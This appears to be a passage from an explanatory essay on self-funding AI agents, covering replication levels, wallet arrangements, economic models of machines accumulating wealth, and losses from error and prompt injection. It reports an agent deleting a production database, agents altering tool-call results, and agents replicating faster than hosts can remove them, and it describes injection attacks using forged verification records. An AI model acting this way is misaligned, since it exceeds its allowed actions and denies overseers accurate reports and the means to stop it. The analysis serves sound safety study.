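An agent that stakes half its balance has by far the highest average balance, because a few extremely lucky runs gain enormously. Almost all the other runs lose nearly everything. A deployer who tells an agent to maximise its expected balance is therefore asking for the strategy in the table that is worst for the agent's survival.

The Kelly rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the odds. If the bet really wins only half the time, an agent staking 10% shrinks its balance by about 0.5% per bet. Many investors therefore stake half the Kelly share or less. In this example, half the share gives about three-quarters of the growth rate if the estimate is right.

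A self-funding agent's bills also don't shrink when its balance does. A $100 bet from the table makes $10 on average, so an agent with $1,000 needs 2.4 bets a day to cover daily costs of $24. If its balance falls to $500, the rule cuts each bet to $50, and the agent needs almost five a day or must take bigger risks than the rule recommends. In theory, an agent that always stakes a fixed share of its balance never quite reaches zero, but it can run out of money if it also has to pay $24 a day.

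### When copies outlast the original

Qu and colleagues set out four levels of independence, each of which removes a way of stopping the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | How someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its logins |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money, pay for services and cover its costs | The host shuts it down, whatever its balance |
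| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers and move its keys, rules and memory there | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own methods and code | No single organisation can |

The shops are at level 1, since Andon Labs or Anthropic supplies whatever they lack. Spore.fun's agents combine parts of levels 2 and 3. An agent need not reach the levels in order, because an unprofitable agent could still make copies if someone else paid for them, knowingly or not.

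At level 3, the group of copies can continue after any one of them has stopped. For this to happen, according to Qu and colleagues, new copies must appear faster than existing ones are taken down. Suppose that, on average, each copy makes another every 20 days and hosts remove it after 25 days. The rates are then 0.05 and 0.04 per copy per day, so the expected number of copies grows by about 1% a day and doubles in about ten weeks.

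A group that meets the condition can still die out, because a single copy may disappear before it has made another. If removals happen independently at these rates, a group that starts with one copy has an 80% chance of eventually dying out (0.04/0.05). With ten copies, the chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But removals are not independent when copies use the same model provider or hosting company, because one decision by that company could stop them all.

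An agent must also be able to afford to copy itself. Suppose each copy costs $24 a day to run and makes a new copy every 20 days, giving it $1,000. That adds $50 a day, so each copy must earn $74 a day, about three times its running cost. Without that income, the copies would divide a shrinking reserve and probably run out of money sooner.

### Sharing a wallet with the deployer

Copies that earn money need some rule about who keeps it. Qu and colleagues describe three.

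With independent wallets, each copy keeps its own earnings. The deployer gets nothing and cannot stop a copy by withdrawing its funds. This arrangement gives the copies the most protection from interference, but it mainly appeals to deployers who are running an experiment or don't want the copies traced to them.

With a shared wallet, all the copies pay into and draw on one fund that the deployer set up. The deployer can take the profits, and can also cut off the copies' money by emptying the fund. Sharing a fund pools the copies' risks. If ten of the agents with the 5% daily chance of a $600 job each start with $1,000 and keep separate funds, each has a 44% chance of going broke. If they share one $10,000 fund and their incomes are independent, the chance that the fund ever runs out is less than one in 3,000. But one faulty copy with unrestricted access could spend the whole fund.

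The third arrangement gives each copy a private wallet for its costs and a second wallet shared with the deployer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy pays part of the surplus into the shared wallet. With a threshold of $1,000 and a share of 50%, a copy holding $1,400 would send $200. The deployer can earn a profit but cannot stop the copies by emptying the shared wallet.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear before fully independent copies, because those arrangements pay the deployer. This seems right, so early self-funding agents will probably have someone who profits from them. Investigators can try to follow the payments to that person, though this would not settle whether the person is liable.

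### What still prevents this

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, citing the 2.5% pass rate on freelance projects. The newer results weaken that reason for caution, but their other reasons have held up better.

Few tests measure both revenue and cost. The Remote Labor Index comes close, since it calculates how much a client would save by using an agent, but it counts a failed project as a saving of zero. That is fair for a client who pays only for accepted work, but an agent that pays its own bills loses $50 on a failed attempt that cost $50. An agent could therefore show large savings for clients while running out of money itself.

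Reliability over long periods is another obstacle. An agent often works from its own earlier output, so a small mistake can affect everything that follows. If each step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake, the agent has a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without one. It can also lose track of its own decisions. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the San Francisco shop manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

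Agents also struggle to improve themselves safely. Changing an agent's memory, instructions or code can break something that used to work, and an agent without a sponsor has nobody to notice the damage. In Project Vend, people chose the newer models, supplied the tools and rewrote the instructions. A level 4 agent would have to make such improvements itself and pay for the ones that failed.

Qu and colleagues argue that these problems will delay self-funding agents but not rule them out, since an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, and only some of the time. The blog-writing agent may have managed this for a week. To last, such an agent would need to save enough in profitable weeks to cover its costs in unprofitable ones, and find other work when its platform stopped paying.

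## What follows if agents keep saving and reinvesting

An agent that builds up a reserve to survive bad weeks has no obvious reason to stop once the reserve is large enough. It has no food, retirement or children to pay for, so it can reinvest everything it earns beyond its running costs. If many agents did this for long enough, they might end up with a large share of the world's wealth. That depends mostly on whether their investments outperform everyone else's, and for how long.

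### How fast a small share can grow

Suppose agents start with 0.01% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. If *w* is the agents' starting share, *a* is their growth rate and *h* is everyone else's, they reach half of all wealth after *t* years:

*t* = ln((1 − *w*)/*w*) / ln((1 + *a*)/(1 + *h*))

Here that is about 198 years. If the agents' wealth grows by 20% a year, it is about 69.

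If we ignore wages, wealth grows by its return minus what its holder spends. Suppose everyone else earns 7% a year on their wealth and spends 2% of it, which gives the 5% growth. The table varies the agents' return and spending separately.

| Agents' return | Agents' spending | Growth of their wealth | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 5% | Never |
| 7% | Nothing | 7% | 488 |
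| 10% | 2% | 8% | 327 |
| 10% | Nothing | 10% | 198 |
| 20% | 2% | 18% | 79 |
| 20% | Nothing | 20% | 69 |

Agents that earn the same 7% return as people but spend nothing need almost five centuries, while agents that earn 20% and spend at the same rate as people need 79 years. In this example, spending less can add at most two percentage points to an agent's growth, because spending can't fall below zero. Returns have no such limit, so higher returns account for most of the result.

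The example's starting share of 0.01% is generous. If the world's private wealth is around $500 trillion, that share is $50 billion, more than ten times what ASPERN found in vaults with signs of automated execution, and the money in those vaults belongs to depositors. The agents that passed TRM's strict test might hold $33,000 between them. They would need about 504 years at 10% growth, or 176 at 20%, to reach the same end point. Cutting the starting sum by a factor of 1.5 million makes the wait only about two and a half times as long, so the doubtful assumption is that agents would keep a steady advantage for decades or centuries.

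### Patient savers and accurate investors

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, considered households that save different amounts because some are more patient than others. Each household has a discount factor, β, which is how much it values consumption a year from now compared with the same consumption today. If the return on capital is *r*, a household builds up wealth when β(1 + *r*) is greater than 1 and runs it down when it is less than 1.

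Suppose capital returns 4%, and some households have a discount factor of 0.97 while others have 0.95. The more patient households save, because 0.97 × 1.04 is about 1.009, which is above 1. The impatient households spend more than they earn, because 0.95 × 1.04 is 0.988, which is below 1. As the patient households add capital, its return falls, and they stop adding to it when the return reaches about 3.1%. The impatient households are still running down their wealth at that return, so they end up with no capital and live on their wages.

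In Becker's model, thrift alone is enough to produce extreme concentration of wealth, given unlimited time, and an agent that consumes almost nothing resembles a very patient household. But the model assumes that everyone earns the same return, that patience never changes, that households live forever, and that they cannot borrow against future wages. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers who start with nothing, and find that less patient people may then keep some capital. They also find that ordinary policies (public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital) can move an economy from Becker's outcome to this less concentrated one.

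Investors also differ in how well they predict the future, which Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied in 1992. As *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules* summarises their result, if all traders save at the same rate and keep their portfolios within certain bounds, a trader who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will eventually dominate the market and drive out any trader who doesn't eventually invest in the same way. This strategy is another form of the Kelly rule.

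In a later paper, savings rates can differ. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. A trader who doesn't survive need not go bankrupt, but has a share of consumption that shrinks towards zero. For repeated independent bets, the trader with the highest value of this score survives:

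ln β − *I*

Here *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin once a year. One knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, for a score of −0.0513. The other has a discount factor of 0.97 but thinks heads has a 60% chance, which makes *I* about 0.0204 and the score −0.0509. The patient trader therefore outlasts the accurate one, but the difference in scores is so small that the patient trader's consumption would take over 1,600 years to double relative to the other's.

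An agent could therefore survive with mediocre forecasts if it spent little enough. However, Blume and Easley find that these conclusions can fail in incomplete markets, where attitudes to risk also affect survival. Real markets are incomplete. For example, an agent that earns its income on one platform probably can't buy insurance against a change in the platform's rules. These results make it plausible that thrifty agents would increase their share of wealth, but don't establish that such agents would come to hold most of it.

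This can happen even if no agent wants money. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that actually make profits, whatever their reasoning or motives. Similarly, if most deployers regularly empty their agents' wallets and a few forget to, the agents whose wallets were not emptied will eventually have the most money.

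### Competing for land and energy

Becker's impatient households lose their capital but still have their wages. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek asks what happens when machines compete for the wages too. He treats humans and machines as the same kind of economic entity. Both absorb resources, supply labour, and grow or shrink in number depending on how much they absorb. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, but the economic function is the same.

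In the simplest version, output *Y* depends on a fixed supply of land and energy, *T*, and on the labour of both groups:

*Y* = *T*^α (*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)^(1 − α)

*L*ₕ and *L*ₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, *A*ₕ and *A*ₘ are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of land and energy.

Suppose that share is one half, and that a human and a machine each need one unit of output to keep going. Choose units so that, without machines, the economy supports one billion people. Then add machines that are four times as productive as people.

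If people own all the land and energy, the economy can support 1.33 billion people and 0.67 billion machines. The machines earn only their upkeep. Each person receives 0.25 units in wages and 0.75 in rent, just enough to live on. People as a group are better off with the machines because the economy can support more people. But a person who owned no land would earn a quarter of what it takes to survive.

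If machines own all the land and energy, the economy supports four billion machines and no people. Anyone looking for work would be offered 0.125 units, half the previous wage. The technology and natural resources are the same in both cases, and only ownership differs.

An economy containing only machines can work because machines buy what other machines produce. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs humans to provide demand. As machines become ever more productive, the number of humans in the model falls towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

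- Humans keep all the income from land and other fixed resources, so that machines have no property rights over them.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to produce what humans consume.
- Human labour is essential for something that machines cannot do without.

The second condition already fails for electricity and for land near power lines. The third holds today, since people build and maintain the chips and power stations that agents run on, but robots could weaken it. Saving could undermine the first. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, another 2018 presentation, Korinek lists higher productivity and greater patience as ways for machines to gain resources within a market economy, along with extracting money through superior intelligence and taking it by force.

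The prediction about population is the weakest part of the model. Like Thomas Malthus in 1798, the model assumes that population rises and falls with income, but in many rich countries birth rates fell as incomes rose. The model also has no government. However, the split between wages and rent doesn't depend on the Malthusian assumption. If machines do most work more cheaply than people, people will need income from something they own or from the state.

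Korinek's way of counting can also make machines seem richer than they are. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) classifies investment as machine absorption, which came to $3.6 trillion a year, or 18% of American GDP, in the second quarter of 2018. But people and companies owned nearly all the equipment and buildings behind that figure, so it is a poor measure of what machines control.

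### When machines copy themselves

In Korinek's model, machines take over only if they acquire property. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach an equally bleak result in an economy where people own everything.

A firm buys a machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software then divides its output between new machines, which run the same software, and goods for people. In the efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement and uses the rest of its output for goods. But copying errors sometimes change the software so that a machine makes slightly more than one copy. The number of machines with this fault then grows with each generation.

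Prices can stop the fault from spreading if buyers understand the software perfectly. Buyers can refuse to pay anything for a faulty machine, so the firm that has one can't profit from the extra copies. The firm therefore cuts the machine's electricity until the machine makes no more than one copy.

If buyers have only an imprecise measure of how many machines a seller's machine has produced, a tiny fault is very hard to detect but still gives a machine a slight advantage in numbers. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the imprecision, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

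Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 machines in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives itself away only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap every copy in those cases, the number of faulty machines is multiplied in each generation by:

1.01 × 0.995 = 1.00495

If one machine in a million is faulty at first, faulty machines catch up with the others after about 2,800 generations. If the measure is ten times as precise, even the fastest-spreading fault takes about 276,000 generations. The theorem covers only where the economy ends up, and good but imperfect monitoring could delay that outcome for so long that it hardly matters.

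The proof also assumes that errors close to the maximum are extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine making 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time, and scrapping its copies would be enough to stop the fault. The result therefore does not show that every imperfection leads to disaster.

Firms in the model can unplug machines, but each firm acts alone and takes prices as given. The model has no regulator to inspect software, and the owners of electricity keep supplying it even when they receive nothing in return. Real owners would surely object well before consumption reached zero. The model is more useful for understanding small deviations by agents with wallets. A deployer would notice if an agent spent all its income on copies of itself, but might easily mistake 1% overspending for the results of a slightly bad month.

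### Agent economies that nobody planned

How much this affects people depends on what agents can buy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. If agents traded only computing credits that nobody could exchange for money, permeability would be low. It is high for agents paid in USDC, because they can spend their earnings on almost anything for sale online.

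Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also distinguish economies that someone designs from those that arise by accident. They expect the current path to lead to a vast agent economy that is accidental and highly permeable. Such an economy can form without anyone deciding to build it. For example, one company lets its agent buy data, another lets its agent sell to that agent, and both use ordinary money because their suppliers want it. At the extreme, agents take part in the existing economy.

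Permeability is also hard for any one participant to reduce. A platform that forbade agents to withdraw their earnings would probably lose them to a platform that allowed it. But agents in a completely sealed economy would be useless to people, because nothing they earned or made could get out. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents with supervised exchange into ordinary money. Such a barrier would slow both an agent trying to turn trading profits into land and a deployer collecting those profits.

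High permeability also passes differences between agents on to their users. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for the people they represented. Suppose a stronger agent saves its user 3% on the purchases it negotiates and costs $20 a month more than a weaker one. A household that spends $500 a month on such purchases would save $15, which is $5 less than the upgrade costs. A household that spends $5,000 would save $150, a net gain of $130. If it invested that gain every month at 5% a year, it would have roughly $53,000 after 20 years.

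The total gain to society may be much smaller than this, since some of what one side gains in a negotiation is money the other side loses. Agents could also negotiate far more often than people do, so a small advantage in each negotiation could add up. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user's agent receives the same budget of a special currency, but they acknowledge that stronger agents might still bid more cleverly. Competition may also make good agents cheap, in which case most of the remaining inequality would come from how much money people had to begin with.

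### Wealth with and without an owner

Most agents that make money will presumably make it for an owner. If an agent turns its owner's $1 million into $10 million, the gain belongs to the owner, so it isn't machine wealth in Korinek's sense. The worry is then inequality between people, and the power that comes with great wealth.

Companies could produce the same inequality on a larger scale. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that human firms are limited in size partly because people communicate slowly and need supervision. A firm that uses AI agents can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others at once, and the data they produce can improve them further. If each additional unit of output costs less than the last, large firms will tend to get larger. They also describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised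 firms into one with a few very large firms that each operate in many industries. They present this as a possibility to study. Better agents could also help small firms compete.

Ownerless assets raise a different problem, because an agent that controls its own money and answers to nobody can keep reinvesting indefinitely without any person benefiting from the wealth. A human owner's fortune usually gets broken up eventually, because owners spend, give money away, divorce and die. If the agent buys computing power or electricity, it competes with people for them. This case comes closest to Korinek's machines with property, though the agent needs only control of the assets, not legal title.

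Some assets fall between the two because they have a legal owner who has little influence over them. Korinek sees large technology companies as early examples of artificial agents, because they absorb and accumulate resources while shareholders have very limited control. A foundation that holds money for an agent, like Truth Terminal's, could be in a similar position if its managers began to follow the agent's suggestions routinely.

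Hadfield and Koh argue that markets for agents will need institutions that human markets take for granted, starting with a way to identify the other party. They describe two ways to establish responsibility for an agent's actions. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an accountable person or company. But the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "make $1 million" may not foresee much of what it does. The other is to let agents be sued in their own names, as companies can be, which would require them to have assets that a court could seize.

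Under the second approach, some saving would help protect people an agent might harm. If an agent with only $1,000 caused $50,000 of damage, its victims would bear most of the loss. An agent with a $50,000 reserve that a court could seize would be a safer trading partner than one whose deployer emptied its wallet every evening. If the reserve were held in sealed hardware that the court could not reach, it would protect the agent but not the people it harmed.

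Records of past conduct could also discourage agents from cheating, if the agents have something to lose. Hadfield and Koh warn that longer records are not always better, because customers may favour a few agents with long, favourable ones. That would give the earliest agents to enter the market another advantage and a larger surplus to reinvest.

### What could stop the compounding

A high return is easier to earn on a small amount of money than on a large one. Suppose total wealth earns an average of 7% a year. Agents that own half of it can earn 10% only if everyone else earns 4%. If they own 90%, everyone else would have to lose 20% a year for the agents to earn the same 10%. The agents' advantage therefore has to shrink as their share of wealth grows, unless they make the whole economy grow faster.

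Rivals would probably reduce the agents' growth advantage much sooner. People can rent the same models and copy successful strategies, which raises everyone else's return too. If the advantage halved every ten years, the 10% agents' share would start at 0.01% and stay below 0.02%, while the 20% agents' share would stay below 0.07%. To take over by compounding, agents would need an advantage that others couldn't copy, or a long series of new ones. The falling costs that Hadfield and Koh describe might provide such an advantage, but mainly to large companies that already have owners.

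Deployers can also take the profits. If agents earn 20% a year and their deployers withdraw half of the profits, the agents take 198 years to hold half of all wealth, instead of 69. If agents earn 10% and deployers withdraw half, the agents' share never rises.

Withdrawals limit accumulation less reliably when there are many agents, because the agents that keep their profits will outgrow the others. Suppose 100 agents each have $1 million and earn 10% a year. The deployers of 99 of them withdraw all the profit, and the last agent reinvests all of its profit. After 50 years, that one agent has $117 million and the other 99 have $99 million in total. This assumes that the agent can keep earning 10% with a hundred times as much money, and that nobody steals from it or switches it off during that time.

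Fixed running costs matter less as an agent gets richer, but an agent competing with others may have to keep buying better models and faster data. Suppose an agent with $1 million earns 10% a year before costs, and its running costs start at $8,760 a year ($24 a day) and rise 20% annually. It would run out of money in the 29th year. If machines bid up the price of electricity, as they could in Korinek's model, costs might rise even for agents that don't upgrade.

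States have the most direct means of stopping accumulation, but ordinary taxes would not slow it much. A 25% tax on everyone's investment income would lower the agents' growth from 10% to 7.5%, but it would also lower other people's growth from 5% to 3.25% if they kept spending 2% of their wealth. Agents would own half of all wealth after about 228 years, 30 years later than without the tax. A tax would have to fall more heavily on agents, or on large fortunes in general, to make much difference.

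To collect any tax, a state also has to know who owes it. Hadfield and Koh note that the Qin dynasty in China imposed legal surnames as early as the fourth century BCE, partly to make people easier to tax. Agents have no equivalent of a legal surname, and if an agent that holds bitcoin has no owner, the tax office has nobody to bill.

States could reach that agent much more easily once it tried to buy the things that matter in Korinek's model, such as land and power stations. These are in some state's territory, and their owners appear in registers or on contracts. An agent with no legal status would need a person or company to hold such property on its behalf. The state could tax that holder or seize the property. The holder could also keep the property, since the agent would have no standing to sue.

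## How agents lose assets through error and manipulation

An agent can lose everything in one transfer. The cause may be a mistake, such as a misread balance, or a message from a thief. Either way, the agent's software signs a valid transfer, and once the blockchain settles it, the money usually comes back only if the recipient returns it.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents. In February 2026 Pash gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent's goal was to turn the $50,000 into $1 million. Strangers created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent the agent 5% of the supply, and arranged for it to receive trading fees. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars'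 worth of the coin at a time and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by Pash (writing as pashpashpash), gives the fullest account of what went wrong. A tool name exceeded a 200-character limit, so the model's provider rejected every further request in that session, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent's files survived, but it had never recorded its LOBSTAR holding in them. It picked up the habit of giving coins away from logs of the old session, but did not learn that it already held about 52 million LOBSTAR.

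A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the coins it had just bought and sent them all. It had intended to send roughly 35,000 coins, the amount $300 bought at the time, but sent about 1,500 times as many.

Accounts differ on how much the agent meant to tip and how much it lost. Marino and Juels put the intended tip at $100, and the agent itself posted that it had meant to send four dollars. Pash's figure of $300 is more credible because it is close to what the user asked for, and the agent may have confused 4 SOL with $4. ForkLog reported that the agent put the loss at "a quarter million dollars", while Pash puts it at roughly $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000.

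These figures all overstate how much the agent could have sold the coins for. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, probably because too few buyers were available for such a large sale. Most of the coins had been a gift, so the mistake cost Pash little of the original $50,000. The publicity brought in more trading fees, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000.

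Some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. The blockchain confirms the transfer and the sale. The explanation is detailed and technically plausible, but it depends on Pash's word and on logs from Pash's own system. If it is right, nobody hacked the agent or tricked it into sending the extra coins, and a limit of $1,000 per transfer would have prevented the loss.

### The aixbt theft

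On 18 March 2025, aixbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55.5 ether, then worth about $100,000. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post from the agent's account that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". The agent's maintainer, who posts as rxbt, disputed this, saying that an intruder got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfers.

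The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the maintainer's statement that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", but suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent with social media posts. It appeared the same day, before anyone had published a detailed technical explanation.

The maintainer's version is more specific, and the maintainer could presumably check the system's logs, but also had an interest in defending the agent. The agent's version is weak evidence because it gave the loss as 30 ether elsewhere and later stopped claiming that someone had baited it. A language model can also produce a plausible explanation of its own behaviour without any record of the cause.

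If the maintainer is right, a model more wary of strangers might not have prevented the theft, because the commands came through a channel meant for its operators. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and replaced its keys. The AIXBT token fell 21% that day, so its holders may have lost more than the thief took, although the theft may not explain the whole fall.

### Misleading text and corrupted memory

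An attacker can also mislead an agent without breaking into a system. A language model receives its user's instructions in the same sequence of text as the web pages, emails and messages it reads, and it doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only supposed to read. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that material so that the model may follow them instead of its user's.

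Alqithami notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that an agent may encounter text meant to manipulate it during a harmless task, such as summarising a page, and that the attack can lead to a transfer within a single interaction. If the same text fooled a chatbot without a wallet, the chatbot might give a bad answer that its user could ignore.

Memory can make the damage last longer. OpenClaw, for example, adds an agent's saved notes to the model's input at the start of every session. If an attacker gets a false payment address into those notes, the agent may send money there weeks later, when the original message is no longer in the model's input. Missing notes can also cause losses, as they did for Lobstar Wilde. An agent can check its notes against the blockchain, but this doesn't always help. Lobstar Wilde read its balance correctly and was wrong only about where the coins had come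 from.

### How often attacks succeed

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an OpenClaw agent on a real server with working email and chat accounts and a small balance in a Solana wallet. They tried 169 attacks that planted text in group chats, emails, documents, web posts or code repositories. Each attack had one of five goals, such as stealing private data or transferring cryptocurrency. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

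Across five models, between 18 and 50 of the 169 attacks succeeded (10.7% to 29.6%). All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. Only three of the other 154 attacks (about 2%) succeeded against the most resistant model, so a deployer using that model could have avoided most of the successful attacks by keeping the agent out of group chats. The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks, and they don't measure how often the agent transferred money.

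*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured payments specifically, using newer models. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people had tried to talk a payment agent in a simulated bank into breaking its rules. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attempts on 14 models. In the contest settings that allowed payments only to certain recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%.

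Uchibeke then added a fixed check that compared each payment with the rules before it went out. With the check, no forbidden recipient received money in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 runs still included a permitted payment. Uchibeke's company developed the check, but Uchibeke has published the data and scoring code for others to examine.

The 0.18% figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Of the 140 failures, 112 came from attempts that included a forged record showing that the recipient had already passed verification. When Uchibeke replayed these attempts with their full conversations, 7.7% succeeded. An attacker who knew this would presumably start with the forgery and skip the methods that almost never worked.

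Neither study estimates how often agents lose money in ordinary use, because every run contained an attack. They also don't measure honest mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's.

### What it costs to give up reversals

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a year, each of $100, and sends one in 200 to the wrong recipient. It would misdirect five payments a year, totaling $500. If the agent pays by blockchain transfer and nobody returns the money, it loses all $500.

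Now suppose it pays by card and makes the same mistakes. Assume that disputes recover 80% of the money on average, and that each dispute takes $10 worth of someone's time. Each mistake then costs $30, so the agent loses $150 a year. The blockchain's finality costs an extra $350 a year, or 35 cents per payment. In general, the extra cost per payment is:

*p*(*rA* − *d*)

Here *p* is the chance of a mistake, *A* is the amount, *r* is the share that disputes recover, and *d* is the cost of a dispute. If a blockchain transfer saves more than 35 cents in fees, it is still cheaper on average. For a $5,000 payment, the saving would have to exceed about $20. For a two-cent weather forecast, finality costs nothing extra, because nobody would spend $10 to dispute two cents.

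These mistakes have a fixed size, but an agent can also send its whole balance, as Lobstar Wilde did with its LOBSTAR. If that happens in one transfer out of 10,000, an agent that makes 1,000 transfers a year has about a 9.5% chance of emptying its wallet within a year. If nobody refills the wallet, the loss depends on how much was in it.

| Balance the agent can spend | Average loss per year | Worst possible loss |
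|---|---|---|
| $200 | $19 | $200 |
| $5,000 | $476 | $5,000 |
| $450,000 | $42,825 | $450,000 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row. Moving nine-tenths of its money to another wallet would reduce the average loss from this kind of mistake as much as making the model ten times less likely to err. Most deployers could move the money in a few minutes, but few could improve the model that much.

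### Who pays for the loss

The deployer usually bears the loss. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, report that OpenAI's 2025 business terms and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a deployer who had paid $2,400 in fees and lost $450,000 could recover about half a percent of the loss, and only after establishing that the company was liable.

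In October 2026, Coinbase announced that customers could let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade in their accounts. Customers choose which portfolios the assistant can use, can preview its orders, and can disconnect it at any time. Daodu (2026), in *Coinbase Now Lets AI Agents Trade in Your Crypto Account*, concludes that these safeguards still leave most of the risk with the customer. Coinbase advises customers to give the assistant only a separate, limited portfolio.

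Refunds may depend on the provider's goodwill. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, Replit's chief executive publicly promised the affected user a refund. A customer who has to argue for a refund may also need logs that the provider holds, and those logs may be unreliable. The evaluation organisation METR investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face and found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

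Hua and colleagues have built a prototype that would automatically pay users when an agent breaks its provider's promises. The provider promises something specific, for example that the agent will pay only approved merchants, and deposits money in a smart contract. Software logs the agent's actions and records fingerprints of the log on a blockchain so that later changes can be detected. If a user reports a broken promise, an independent verifier checks the log, and the contract pays the user if the claim is right. A provider that doesn't produce the log within three days loses the case.

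In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the prototype detected 63.6% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and other relevant details in a structured form. The prototype also wrongly reported a violation in about 7% of the runs in which the agent followed the rules.

The scheme works more like a security deposit than ordinary insurance. It pays a fixed sum for each broken promise, however much the user lost, until the deposit runs out. It also wouldn't have helped Pash, who ran Lobstar Wilde personally, because any payout would have come from Pash's own deposit.

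### When a smart account is safer than a bank

A smart account can refuse to make a mistaken payment. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a guard that simulates each transaction an agent proposes and works out the worst acceptable result. The smart account then carries out the transaction and checks the result in a single step. For example, if an agent tries to trade $10,000 of USDC for ether and would receive too little, the account cancels the whole trade and keeps the USDC. An ordinary bank transfer goes through regardless of what the customer gets in return, although the bank can often reverse a mistaken payment afterwards.

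Ghosh tested the guard in 260 scripted scenarios, using a simulated wallet with about $1.85 million. It stopped 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. A simpler defence, a fixed list of permitted actions and recipients, stopped 100 of the 140 harmful scenarios.

The nine attacks that got through each took small amounts across many trades that looked acceptable individually. A budget of $5,000 per session kept the largest loss to $4,760, about 0.26% of the wallet. A bank customer who recovers 80% of a theft loses more than $4,760 whenever the theft exceeds $23,800. For large balances, a well-configured smart account could therefore limit losses better than an ordinary bank account, even though its transfers can't be reversed.

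Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the guard may do worse against attacks designed by others. The budget also resets with each session, so an attacker who could keep starting new sessions could take more. The account's checks cover only assets on the blockchain, so they can't verify whether a hotel room or a shipment of goods was worth the price.

Banks can impose limits too. Uchibeke's check worked in a simulated bank, and a customer with a low transfer limit might be protected by both the limit and a possible reversal. In either system, someone has to keep attackers from changing the limits. A daily cap on aixbt's wallet would have reduced the theft only if the intruder couldn't raise it from the same dashboard.

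## What earlier autonomous traders did to markets

When an agent loses its own money, the loss falls mostly on its deployer, but its trades can also change the prices that everyone else pays. Researchers have studied such effects since the early 1990s, using programs that trade without a person approving each order. Most of these programs followed a few fixed rules and were far less capable than today's AI agents, but they still provide evidence of what happens to a market when software does much of the trading.

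### Random traders that found good prices

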